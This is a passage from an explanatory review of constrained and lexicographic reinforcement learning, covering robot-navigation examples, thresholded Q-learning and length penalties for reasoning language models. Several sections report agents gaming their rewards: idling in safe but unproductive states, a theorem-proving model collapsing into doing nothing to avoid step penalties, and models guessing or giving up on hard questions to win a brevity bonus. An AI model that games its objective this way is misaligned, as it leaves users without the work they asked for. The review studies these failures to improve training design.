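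Two other methods fared much worse. Sauté tries to keep the cost of every run within a limit, and the other limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. Pan and colleagues tabulate average costs for successful, failed and all runs, which imply how often each method succeeded. On PointGoal, for example, Sauté's average cost was 61.0 in successful runs, 81.8 in failed runs and 73.6 overall, so about 61% of its runs must have failed. For RAPCPO, the same calculation comes within four percentage points of the reported rates.

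| Task | RAPCPO | RESPO | CVaR limit | Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 79%, cost 62 | 80%, cost 133 | 45%, cost 97 | 39%, cost 74 |
| FixedWing | 89%, cost 37 | 92%, cost 78 | 45%, cost 51 | 36%, cost 44 |
| Hopper | 91%, cost 43 | 95%, cost 73 | 52%, cost 69 | 43%, cost 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 78%, cost 43 | 84%, cost 82 | 37%, cost 57 | 35%, cost 51 |

RESPO, which limits average cost, succeeded about as often as RAPCPO but at roughly twice the cost. Sauté and the CVaR method often kept costs down by idling in what Pan and colleagues describe as safe but unproductive regions. Every action on these tasks had a cost, so moving towards the goal always used up some of the allowance.

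This result is probably due in part to how Pan and colleagues set the limit, which they based on RAPCPO's average cost. RESPO had to meet the limit only on average, but Sauté had to meet it in every run, even though many of RAPCPO's own runs presumably exceeded it. In the earlier example, a trip takes 20 steps with the gate open and 80 with it closed, and the average is 23. An agent required to finish every trip within 23 steps would have to abandon every trip with the gate closed. The comparison therefore shows how badly a strict limit can work when the cost is unavoidable, but it is little evidence about strict limits on crashes.

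The required probability p did not control the success rate very precisely either. On Hopper, the agent hardly moved at p = 0. Any p from 0.1 to 0.7 produced a high success rate at a moderate cost, and from 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved. At p = 0.5, the agent succeeded about 94% of the time, because each update tries to improve the goal probability even where the bound is already met. An exact constrained optimum would use the remaining permitted risk to reduce the cost further. This error is on the safe side, but it makes p more like a setting to tune than a prediction of the success rate.

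### Saving energy by taking longer

Lower cost does not necessarily mean faster completion. On the pendulum task, RC-PPO saved energy by swinging back and forth to build up momentum, which took longer than forcing the pendulum upright. RAPCPO also favoured longer, smoother movements on this task. Both methods did what the objective specified, but their slower movements would not suit a designer who wants speed.

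The quadcopter task had the opposite result. RC-PPO first moved downwind instead of flying against the wind, and it arrived sooner and used less energy. According to So and colleagues, the cost in this task included a constant for the power a quadcopter draws to stay in the air. This constant is a fixed time penalty, but it encouraged speed without encouraging a crash because the agent could reduce its cost only by choosing among policies that reached the goal safely.

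The same approach could minimise time directly, with a cost of 1 for every step, but neither So and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested a task where time was the only cost. Lee and colleagues minimised path length under a failure limit, but their example had only two squares, and the agent had a choice in just one of them. All four groups worked in simulation or on small mathematical models, so their results don't show how often a physical robot would fail while it learned.

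## Can an agent learn objectives in strict order?

Unlike a constrained learner, a lexicographic learner would not need a designer to state a limit, because it would complete the task as reliably as possible and then save whatever time it could. Shakerinava and colleagues describe this order, with the goal first and time second, as a common and practical case. A planner that knows every probability can compute such a policy in two stages. Learning one is harder because speed counts only between policies that are equally likely to reach the goal, and probabilities estimated from experience are almost never equal.

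On Map A, for example, the robot can delay the long route by up to 80 steps without lowering its 99% chance of success. After some practice, though, its estimates might be 0.9893 for leaving now and 0.9907 for leaving at step 37. If it strictly prefers the higher estimate, it leaves at step 37. When only noise separates the estimates, every departure time is equally likely to have the highest one, so the robot leaves 40 steps late on average.

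The learner therefore needs a tolerance, a difference below which it treats two estimates as tied. After 1,000 trial runs, an estimate of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.003. A tolerance of 0.02 covers nearly all of that noise and still rules out the short route, which succeeds in 90% of runs. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot would treat the two routes as tied and take the short one because it is faster.

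If the 90-step detour is open, a tolerance of 0.02 also makes the robot ignore the detour's advantage of 0.001. The robot then takes the long route, as it would if the designer had allowed slack.

### Q-learning with thresholds

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted Q-learning to ordered objectives in 1998. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes their method as clipping every estimate at a threshold. With a threshold of 0.98 for completion, estimates of 0.9893 and 0.9907 both become 0.98, so they tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes the 1998 algorithm as a comparison with zero tolerance. The two accounts are compatible if clipping produces the ties that a tolerance would otherwise allow.

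The family of methods that grew out of this is called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ). The agent keeps a separate table of estimates for each objective. Apart from occasional random moves for exploration, it chooses an action in three steps:

1. Start with all available actions.
2. For each objective except the last, in order of rank, discard the actions that are not acceptable.
3. Among those left, take the action with the highest estimate for the last objective.

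In the 1998 version, an action is acceptable if no other has a higher clipped estimate. Li and Czarnecki, who applied TLQ to urban driving in 2019, instead accepted every action within a fixed slack of the best one. They also changed how the agent learns its estimates. After action a in state s gives reward r and leads to state s′, their rule is:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′))

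Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that are acceptable under all higher-ranked objectives. For the top objective, it covers every action.

### An agent that stops beside the goal

The update rule comes from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This is correct for an ordinary agent, which will take the best next action. But a TLQ agent may take another acceptable action that scores better on the second objective. Its table for the first objective then describes a policy it does not follow.

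Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate the consequences in a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a bad square in between. A safe path round the right-hand side takes four moves instead of two. Reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding bad squares second. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the first table contains these values:

| Position | Move | Estimated value for reaching the goal |
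|---|---|---|
| Start | Up, onto the bad square | 0.9 |
| Start | Right, onto the safe path | 0.729 |
| Corner beside the goal | Left, into the goal | 1 |
| Corner beside the goal | Right, into the wall | 0.9 |

No single slack works, because the agent needs at least 0.171 to take the safe path but less than 0.1 to rule out walking into the wall at the corner. With a slack of 0.171, both moves at the corner are acceptable and neither touches a bad square, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. It can push against the wall forever, while the values in its table are still calculated as if it will turn left next time. The same conflict arises for any discount factor above about 0.62, and designers usually choose values close to 1.

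Clipping does no better. With a threshold of 1, only the final move qualifies, so the agent chooses every other move by the first objective alone and walks across the bad square. Lowering the threshold to 0.729 permits the safe path but also lets the agent walk into the wall. Without discounting, every move in the maze has a value of 1, so the agent again has no reason to finish.

Ranking time second removes this particular trap, because every push against the wall uses up a step. Vamplew and colleagues found in 2011 that TLQ worked on Deep Sea Treasure, a test problem whose second objective is to finish quickly. Tercan and Prabhu believe this second objective is why the failure did not appear in the earlier experiments.

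Even when the second objective makes the agent finish, the agent may take detours the designer does not want. In a taller maze, four rows contain bad squares, and avoiding any row takes two extra moves. The bad squares carry a penalty of 5 in the first and last of these rows and 4 in the middle two. A designer might want the agent to avoid only the worse squares. But with γ = 0.9, the detour round the last row lowers the first objective by 0.171 and the detour round the row before it by only 0.139, because discounting makes the loss smaller in rows farther from the goal. Any slack that permits the detour round the last row also permits the less useful one before it. An undiscounted goal probability would avoid this problem, because two extra moves do not change it if the path is sure to reach the goal.

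### Repairs that partly work

Tercan and Prabhu first tried SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. The policy oscillated constantly. SARSA's convergence proof requires the agent to end up choosing the action with the highest estimate, but a thresholded agent sometimes chooses another by design.

They then gave the second objective a tolerance too and used the first objective to choose among the remaining actions. At the corner of the small maze, both moves are equally good at avoiding bad squares, so the agent turns left into the goal. But the two tolerances interact in complicated ways, and the results were highly sensitive to both.

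A third repair updates the first table with the action that the agent would choose by the second objective. This stops the agent from relying on a left turn it never makes, but it can start a cycle. Suppose the threshold is 0.85. While the agent turns left at the corner, walking into the wall has a value of 0.9, which is acceptable. Once the agent switches to the wall, that value falls towards 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and drops below the threshold. The agent then turns left again, the value rises back above the threshold, and the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can keep the policy steady, but how good that policy is depends on the initial estimates.

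The most reliable fix applies when the first objective accumulates along the way, a case in which TLQ ignores what the agent has already collected or spent. Tercan and Prabhu's example is a driver who wants to reach the most enjoyable destination within a toll budget. Adding the remaining budget to the state turns this into an ordinary problem with a single reward, for which convergence proofs exist. The reward is zero until the trip ends, then positive if the driver stayed within budget and negative otherwise. Until the agent learns to stay within budget, ending the trip anywhere scores worse than driving on, so it may learn to avoid all destinations.

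Tercan and Prabhu note that many constrained methods apply directly when there is only one threshold and one open-ended objective. A threshold on completion with time ranked second is such a case. Designers need separate algorithms for strict order mainly when they don't know which levels are achievable or have several thresholds that may conflict.

### How small the tolerance must be

Skalse and colleagues prove that a lexicographic form of Q-learning converges to the right policy in finite problems. Their conditions include bounded rewards, trying every action in every state infinitely often, and either discounting or certainty that every run ends. The tolerance must also be positive and smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. As written, this condition is impossible to meet when two actions tie exactly, which is the case that matters here. The proof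 works if the condition refers to the smallest nonzero difference.

A designer rarely knows that difference. On Map A with the detour open, it is at most 0.001. For an arbitrary tolerance τ, Skalse and colleagues prove only that the agent's eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same bound as for slack at every step. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing if the first objective is a probability, because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

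One remedy is to shrink the tolerance during training, but no faster than the errors in the estimates. Suppose the estimates for two tied actions still differ by about 1/√n after n trials of each. If the tolerance is 1/n, then after 100 trials it is 0.01 while the estimates differ by about 0.1, so the agent discards one of the actions by mistake, and more practice does not help. A tolerance of 1 divided by the fourth root of n stays above the errors, but it takes about 15,000 trials to fall below the 0.09 gap between the long and short routes, and a trillion to fall below the 0.001 gap between the detour and the long route. Skalse and colleagues expect slow shrinking to work in practice, and conjecture that tying the tolerance to how fast the estimates are changing could give a formal guarantee.

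### Two objectives at two speeds

Policy-gradient methods adjust a list of numbers, θ, that defines the policy, instead of comparing actions one by one. To improve an objective K, they move θ in the direction of its gradient, ∇K.

In Skalse and colleagues' version, the agent improves all objectives at the same time but at different speeds. With completion K₁ and speed K₂, each update is:

change in θ = β₁∇K₁ + β₂(∇K₂ + λ∇K₁)

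The learning rate for speed, β₂, shrinks faster than the rate for completion, β₁, so the policy learns to complete the task before speed has much influence. The algorithm records the completion level it has reached and raises the multiplier λ whenever completion falls more than a small tolerance below that level. In effect, the agent learns its own completion bound.

Collecting terms gives a weight of β₁ + λβ₂ on completion and β₂ on speed, so each update follows a weighted sum, much as in training with a step penalty. Here, though, the weights keep changing until the agent maintains its level of completion. The tolerance is still needed because the multiplier method requires at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin.

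Skalse and colleagues prove that the method has the same convergence guarantee as the learning algorithm it builds on. Their version of A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves it. Their version of PPO approaches the best policy overall under strong assumptions, including very wide neural networks.

### Did the trained agents respect the order?

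On randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. Skalse and colleagues then compared their methods with three constrained learners in larger simulations, running each method ten times in each simulation. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within set ranges, and VaR_AC keeps the cost below a limit with 95% probability. The lexicographic agents received no limit and had cost as their first priority.

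| Task | Ranked first | Ranked second | Cost limit for constrained methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Keep a cart in a safe region | Raise the pole on the cart | 10 |
| GridNav | Avoid unsafe squares | Reach the goal quickly | 5 |
| Intersection | Avoid collisions | Drive to the destination | 1 |

The paper plots the rewards and costs as curves without listing final values, so only the ranking of the methods is clear.

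GridNav most closely resembles the robot on Map A, though it puts safety first instead of completion. A random push moves the agent in 10% of steps. The Q-learning version was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. Strictly ranking safety first can require this when the journey carries any risk. The tolerance may also have contributed, because Skalse and colleagues set it to 5% of the best estimated value, which is close to zero when the best policy incurs almost no cost.

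The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO mostly reached the goal and earned the highest rewards, with safety similar to RCPO and VaR_AC. The Q-learning version was even safer, so the A2C and PPO versions seem to have given up some safety, the first-ranked objective, to gain speed. A designer would probably prefer their policies, but these policies did not follow the strict order.

In CartSafe, a perfect lexicographic agent would earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region, because a policy that does this exists. The Q-learning version earned the most reward among the safer policies but sometimes left the region. The policy-gradient versions kept costs lower but earned less reward. RCPO and AproPO earned more reward than the policy-gradient versions and less than the Q-learning version.

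In Intersection, all methods collided about as often as a random driver but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" when the first objective is too hard. A car that learns to arrive but not to avoid crashes is a poor fallback for a designer who ranked avoiding collisions first because it matters most. The methods also don't guarantee safety during training.

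### Removing the harmful part of an update

Tercan and Prabhu's own algorithm does not optimize the second objective until the first reaches its threshold. It then follows the gradient of the second objective, but removes the part that would harm the first. Uchibe and Doya used a similar projection in 2008 for constraints without a ranking.

Let a be the gradient of the first objective and g the gradient of the second. If they point in conflicting directions, so that their dot product g·a is negative, the simplest projection is:

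u = g − (g·a / a·a) × a

The result, u, is perpendicular to a, so an infinitely small step along u leaves the first objective unchanged. Real steps are larger and can still lower that objective when the surface is curved. Tercan and Prabhu therefore rotate u slightly towards a, by an angle Δ that the designer chooses.

Their two-variable test problem allows a calculation by hand. Both functions are to be as large as possible, and the first must stay at or above −0.5:

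F₁ = −4x² − y² + xy

F₂ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)²

At x = 0.35 and y = 0, F₁ is −0.49, just above the threshold, and F₂ is −0.673. The gradients are a = (−8x + y, x − 2y) = (−2.8, 0.35) and g = (2 − 2x, 1 − 2y) = (1.3, 1). Their dot product is −3.29, so they conflict. Since a·a = 7.9625, the projection is:

u = (1.3, 1) + 0.413 × (−2.8, 0.35) = (0.143, 1.145)

The table compares three steps of size 0.1, in which the change in x and y is 0.1 times the direction.

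| Direction | New (x, y) | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, without projection | (0.480, 0.100) | −0.884 | −0.430 |
| Projected to a right angle with a | (0.364, 0.114) | −0.502 | −0.553 |
| Projected to 88° from a (Δ = 2°) | (0.360, 0.111) | −0.491 | −0.561 |

Following g alone improves F₂ most but breaks the threshold badly. The right-angle projection narrowly breaks it. Turning the direction by two degrees keeps F₁ above −0.5 and loses very little of the improvement in F₂.

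Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, the algorithm never lowers an objective that has already reached its threshold. The proof assumes smooth, concave functions, which have no misleading local peaks. The expected return of a neural-network policy generally does not have this shape, and a learner also has to estimate the return's gradients from noisy runs.

The experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In a maze with 20 squares, avoiding bad squares ranked first and time second. The first objective included a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent could not maximise it by standing still. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In the other maze experiment, reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding bad squares second. Only four of ten runs met the same standard after 4,000 episodes.

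The training curve of one successful run in that second experiment shows that the agent temporarily failed to keep the objectives in order. It reached the goal often at first, then less often as it began to avoid bad squares, and later improved on both. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that it was drawn for a time to policies that do nothing.

The third test was a tree in which five left-or-right choices lead to one of 32 fruits, each with six nutritional values to compare in order. The projection method found the correct fruit with a suitable Δ, while TLQ and the right-angle projection failed. The result was sensitive to Δ, so the designer has one more number to tune.

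### Learning ordered temporal-logic goals

Hahn and colleagues took another approach in 2021, for ranked goals stated in temporal logic. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, the method reduces these goals to a form that suits model-free learners, which do not need to know the transition probabilities. Tercan and Prabhu describe the result as an MDP with a single objective. A single number can be enough within one finite problem, as with Kolobov and colleagues' large penalty for dead ends.

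A run either achieves or fails each goal in such a list, so the list can include "reach the goal within 20 steps" but not "reach the goal as fast as possible". A designer who wants speed as the second objective would have to express it as one or more deadlines.

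## What happens when the time saved is a language model's reasoning?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Stopping early earns nothing extra, so the model may keep checking a solution it has already found, and the extra tokens cost money and keep users waiting. Storm's strategies wandered on Frozen Lake because their objective also didn't reward finishing early.

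When a language model reasons, each token is a step, accuracy is the probability of reaching the goal, and a length penalty is a step penalty. A model is reckless if it saves tokens by guessing wrongly, and idling if it reasons until it runs out of tokens. An agent that refuses to act is also idling.

The analogy is loose, though. Unlike a crash, a wrong answer is reversible because the user can ask again, and a model that notices a mistake can backtrack before answering. The model also has no safe way to wait, because an answer cut off by the token limit normally counts as wrong. A minimum accuracy is therefore a completion bound, not a failure bound. Saving time also does not always add risk. If much of the reasoning is redundant, a model can become both faster and more accurate.

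### What a length penalty does to hard questions

The simplest method subtracts a constant c for every token. Suppose a model can either reason carefully or guess, and c is 0.0001.

| Question | Approach | Chance of being right | Tokens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reason | 95% | 500 | 0.90 |
| Easy | Guess | 20% | 50 | 0.195 |
| Hard | Reason | 60% | 10,000 | −0.40 |
| Hard | Guess | 5% | 200 | 0.03 |

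The model reasons about the easy question but guesses at the hard one. The same problem arose with Maps A and B, but here one training set contains both kinds of question.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares many ways of shortening the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with results averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks. The original model scored 48.6% with 10,280 tokens per answer. A length penalty from the Kimi 1.5 project cut the average length to 4,050 tokens, but accuracy fell to 35.0%. ShorterBetter, which penalises departures from a target length, cut it to 2,211 tokens and scored 41.1%. Its answers clustered below 320 tokens, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that it often shortens answers too much.

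Other shaped penalties did well in the same comparison. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) raised accuracy to 53.4% with 3,979 tokens. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), ALP samples several answers to each question, uses their accuracy to estimate the question's difficulty, and scales the penalty to that estimate. A length penalty therefore need not lower accuracy, but applying the same penalty per token to every question is a poor choice.

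### Comparing length only among correct answers

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use a reward that comes close to a lexicographic order:

reward = 1 + α / (number of tokens)^γ if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Every correct answer, however long, scores more than 1 and so outranks every wrong one. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer scores 1.4 at 100 tokens and 1.04 at 10,000. Cutting 300 tokens from a 400-token answer raises the reward by 0.2, but cutting 300 from a 10,000-token answer raises it by only 0.0006. The reward therefore gives the model almost no incentive to be brief on questions that need long reasoning.

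As with GUBS, the order is strict for single answers but not for policies. A quick method that is right 75% of the time at 100 tokens has an average reward of 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05. A slow method that is always right at 10,000 tokens has a reward of 1.04, so maximizing average reward would still favor the quick one.

Ling and colleagues trained two models on 3,200 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. Their tests also included harder problems, such as the 30 from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

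| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 76.5% | 86.3% | 720 | 411 |
| 1.5B | MATH500 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 5,446 | 3,606 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 27.7% | 33.7% | 15,643 | 13,327 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 92.6% | 90.1% | 1,629 | 218 |
| 7B | MATH500 | 92.4% | 91.3% | 4,141 | 1,906 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 54.7% | 55.7% | 12,816 | 9,056 |

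A rival penalty reduced the larger model's AIME score to 48.7%. This penalty standardises answer lengths within each question, so the difference between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens can affect the penalty as much as the difference between 300 and 600.

Some methods put accuracy first in other ways. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) compares each answer's length with that of earlier correct answers to the same question, and gives no length reward until the model has solved the question once. *AALC* (2025) instead phases in the length reward only as the whole policy's accuracy on a validation set approaches a target.

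The reward in *Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) favours longer reasoning in wrong answers while accuracy is still rising, to encourage exploration. It measures length by counting only the tokens that seem to contribute to the solution. Once accuracy levels off, the reward penalises that length increasingly heavily, to discourage endless attempts at questions the model cannot solve.

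### Minimising length above an accuracy threshold

Gao and colleagues' own method, performance-aware length updating (PALU), starts from a constrained problem for each question:

minimise L subject to (accuracy with at most L tokens) ≥ C

L is a token budget, and training cuts off any answer that exceeds it. In place of a gradually changing multiplier, PALU switches between two extremes. With C = 0.8 and eight answers per question, the rule works as follows:

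- If at least seven of the previous eight answers were correct, lower L by the gap between the longest correct answer and the median correct one.
- If six or fewer were correct, reset L to its maximum of 16,000 tokens.

For example, if the longest correct answer took 4,000 tokens and the median took 2,500, the budget falls by 1,500. The size of the cut depends on how much the lengths of correct answers vary. Gao and colleagues found that the longest correct answers were typically two to three times as long as the shortest. They acknowledge that if all correct answers had the same length, removing one token from the budget could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

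After training on 12,000 mathematics problems, the 1.5B model used 3,537 tokens on average, 65.6% fewer than before, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. This is a gain of 7.6 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative improvement of "15%". Accuracy rose on four of the five benchmarks and fell from 26.0% to 24.2% on the fifth, Minerva. The comparison does not include the same training without length control, so it cannot separate the effect of the constraint from that of the extra training.

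With a threshold of 0.8, PALU tries to save tokens only on questions that the model solves at least 80% of the time. Other questions keep their full budget, so the model can still reason at length about questions it cannot solve. The threshold does not guarantee 80% accuracy, and the trained model solved only 40.0% of AIME problems.

PALU also adapts when questions differ in length. In a test on mathematics, logic and science with models of up to 14 billion parameters, two other methods used a fixed target of 8,000 tokens. They did not shorten the smallest model's science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens.

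### Maximising accuracy within a token budget

A company that knows how much computing it can afford may prefer to fix the length and maximise accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, do this with a limit on the average number of tokens and a multiplier λ that rises when answers exceed the target. The reward is:

reward = correctness − λ × max(0, tokens / target − 1)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the method clips the total to between −1 and 1. Answers shorter than the target earn no bonus, because otherwise the model could earn reward by saying almost nothing.

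Because the reward is clipped at −1, a long enough correct answer scores the same as a wrong one, a consequence that Li and colleagues do not discuss. A wrong answer scores −1 at any length, so extra tokens lower the score only of correct answers, and a quick wrong answer can never beat a slow correct one. With λ = 0.5 and a target of 4,000 tokens, correct answers of 20,000 tokens or more also score −1.

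Li and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with a constant one on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and target | Multiplier | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | none | 15,727 | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | constant | 6,635 | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | adaptive | 5,873 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, original | none | 19,553 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, 12,000 tokens | constant | 15,953 | 73.5% |
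| Qwen3 4B, 12,000 tokens | adaptive | 14,428 | 74.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, 8,000 tokens | constant | 12,072 | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, 8,000 tokens | adaptive | 12,042 | 70.1% |

The abstract's 60% saving applies only to the smaller model, where the adaptive version saved 62.7% of tokens without losing accuracy. On the larger model, the tighter target saved 38.4% but lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points, and the adaptive multiplier hardly improved on the constant one.

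None of the trained models met its target on these tests. The limit applies to the average over the training questions, where the smaller model ended near 2,000 tokens, half its limit. The benchmarks are harder and drew longer answers. Allowing longer answers to harder questions helps accuracy, but an operator cannot treat the target as a ceiling on the tokens used for new questions.

### When the multiplier makes a wrong answer pay

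Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use nearly the same formulation, but a wrong answer scores 0 instead of −1, and they do not clip the total. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 1 − λ. If λ rises to 1.5, the correct answer scores −0.5, and a short wrong one scores more. They prevent this with a ceiling on the multiplier:

largest λ = budget / (maximum length − budget)

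Here the upper limit on the penalty is 2,000 / (4,000 − 2,000) = 1. A penalty within this limit ranks correctness above brevity for any two answers, but if keeping to the budget requires a higher penalty, the model will exceed the budget.

Even with the ceiling, an uncertain attempt can score worse on average than an immediate wrong guess. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time after using 4,000 tokens. At λ = 0.5, the attempt earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, while the wrong guess earns 0. The clipped reward in *LEASH* avoids this problem because a long failed attempt scores no worse than a short failed one.

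Liu and colleagues also tested the version without the one-sided rule. Early in training, the model's answers became extremely short and useless, and the reward dropped sharply. An answer with almost no tokens earns a bonus of about λ, so at λ = 0.3 the model earns more by giving up than by using the whole budget on any question it would solve less than 30% of the time. The model partly recovered, but it finished with slightly lower accuracy than the one-sided version and used 55% more tokens.

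### Does accuracy hold on harder questions?

Averages can hide losses on the questions that need the most reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, another small mathematics model, under four budgets. The next table compares results on AIME with those on MATH, which is easier. GRPO, used here without length control, is a standard training method that compares several answers to the same question.

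| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average tokens, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8% | 85.9% | 5,176 |
| GRPO alone | 29.6% | 85.3% | 3,484 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 34.8% | 85.6% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,750 | 31.2% | 84.8% | 2,410 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 29.6% | 84.4% | 2,119 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 28.1% | 83.8% | 1,643 |

Halving the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered the AIME score by 6.7 points and the MATH score by 1.9. The length constraint explains only part of the losses, since GRPO alone did worse on AIME than the 2,000-token budget. All the training runs cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, whereas the original model averaged 8,140 on AIME. That cutoff probably trained the models not to produce the long solutions that hard problems require.

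The 4B model in *LEASH* shows a similar pattern. With the 8,000-token target, it lost 8.1 points on AIME 2025 and 6.9 on HMMT 2025, another difficult competition, but only 2.7 on the easier AMC problems and 0.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

By contrast, Ling and colleagues' models kept or improved their AIME scores after training only on grade-school problems. Their reward gives little incentive to shorten long answers, and the models still used about 9,000 to 13,000 tokens on AIME. Gao and colleagues do not claim that PALU's savings extend to kinds of questions outside its training data. The evidence suggests that removing redundant tokens does not reduce accuracy, but that accuracy on hard questions drops when the token budget is too small for them. However, the models in these tests are small, and AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

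The form of the penalty may also matter less than these comparisons imply. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses a simple rule, cutting off answers at a limit, and attributes earlier losses of accuracy to poor reinforcement learning. With changes to how training scales rewards and selects questions, it reports cutting output length by more than 70% and achieving higher accuracy than all the earlier methods it compared.

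### Agents that avoid penalties by doing nothing

A model that answers questions has to write something, but an agent that uses tools may be able to avoid penalties by not acting. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained Qwen3-30B, a language model, to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. In one condition, the only training signal was a penalty for each step that Lean rejected. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because a model can avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. The robot on Map A waits for the same reason when its only objective is to avoid failure.

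The three signals without penalties kept the model working in every run. When the penalty was combined with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success. Li and Shi found the results at this scale too variable to trust the exact figures, so they report only which signals prevented collapse.

They advise designers to penalise specific bad actions that software can check, such as deleting a database, but never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. They also recommend keeping the reward for the outcome as the main incentive and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. The agent must have some chance of discovering that alternative, so they add a few demonstrations to its training. In an experiment with a four-stage file-editing task, adding a penalty for every step made learning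 worse, and they consider such a penalty useful only for very long tasks.

A penalty can work well alongside an outcome reward. On TerminalBench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, a smaller Qwen3 model trained on outcomes alone committed 3.71 violations per episode. Adding a penalty for harmful commands reduced this to 0.66. Productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less. But the agent completed only about a tenth of the tasks under either reward, so it is still unclear whether the penalty would slow down a more capable agent. Li and Shi disclose that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes independent replication especially valuable.
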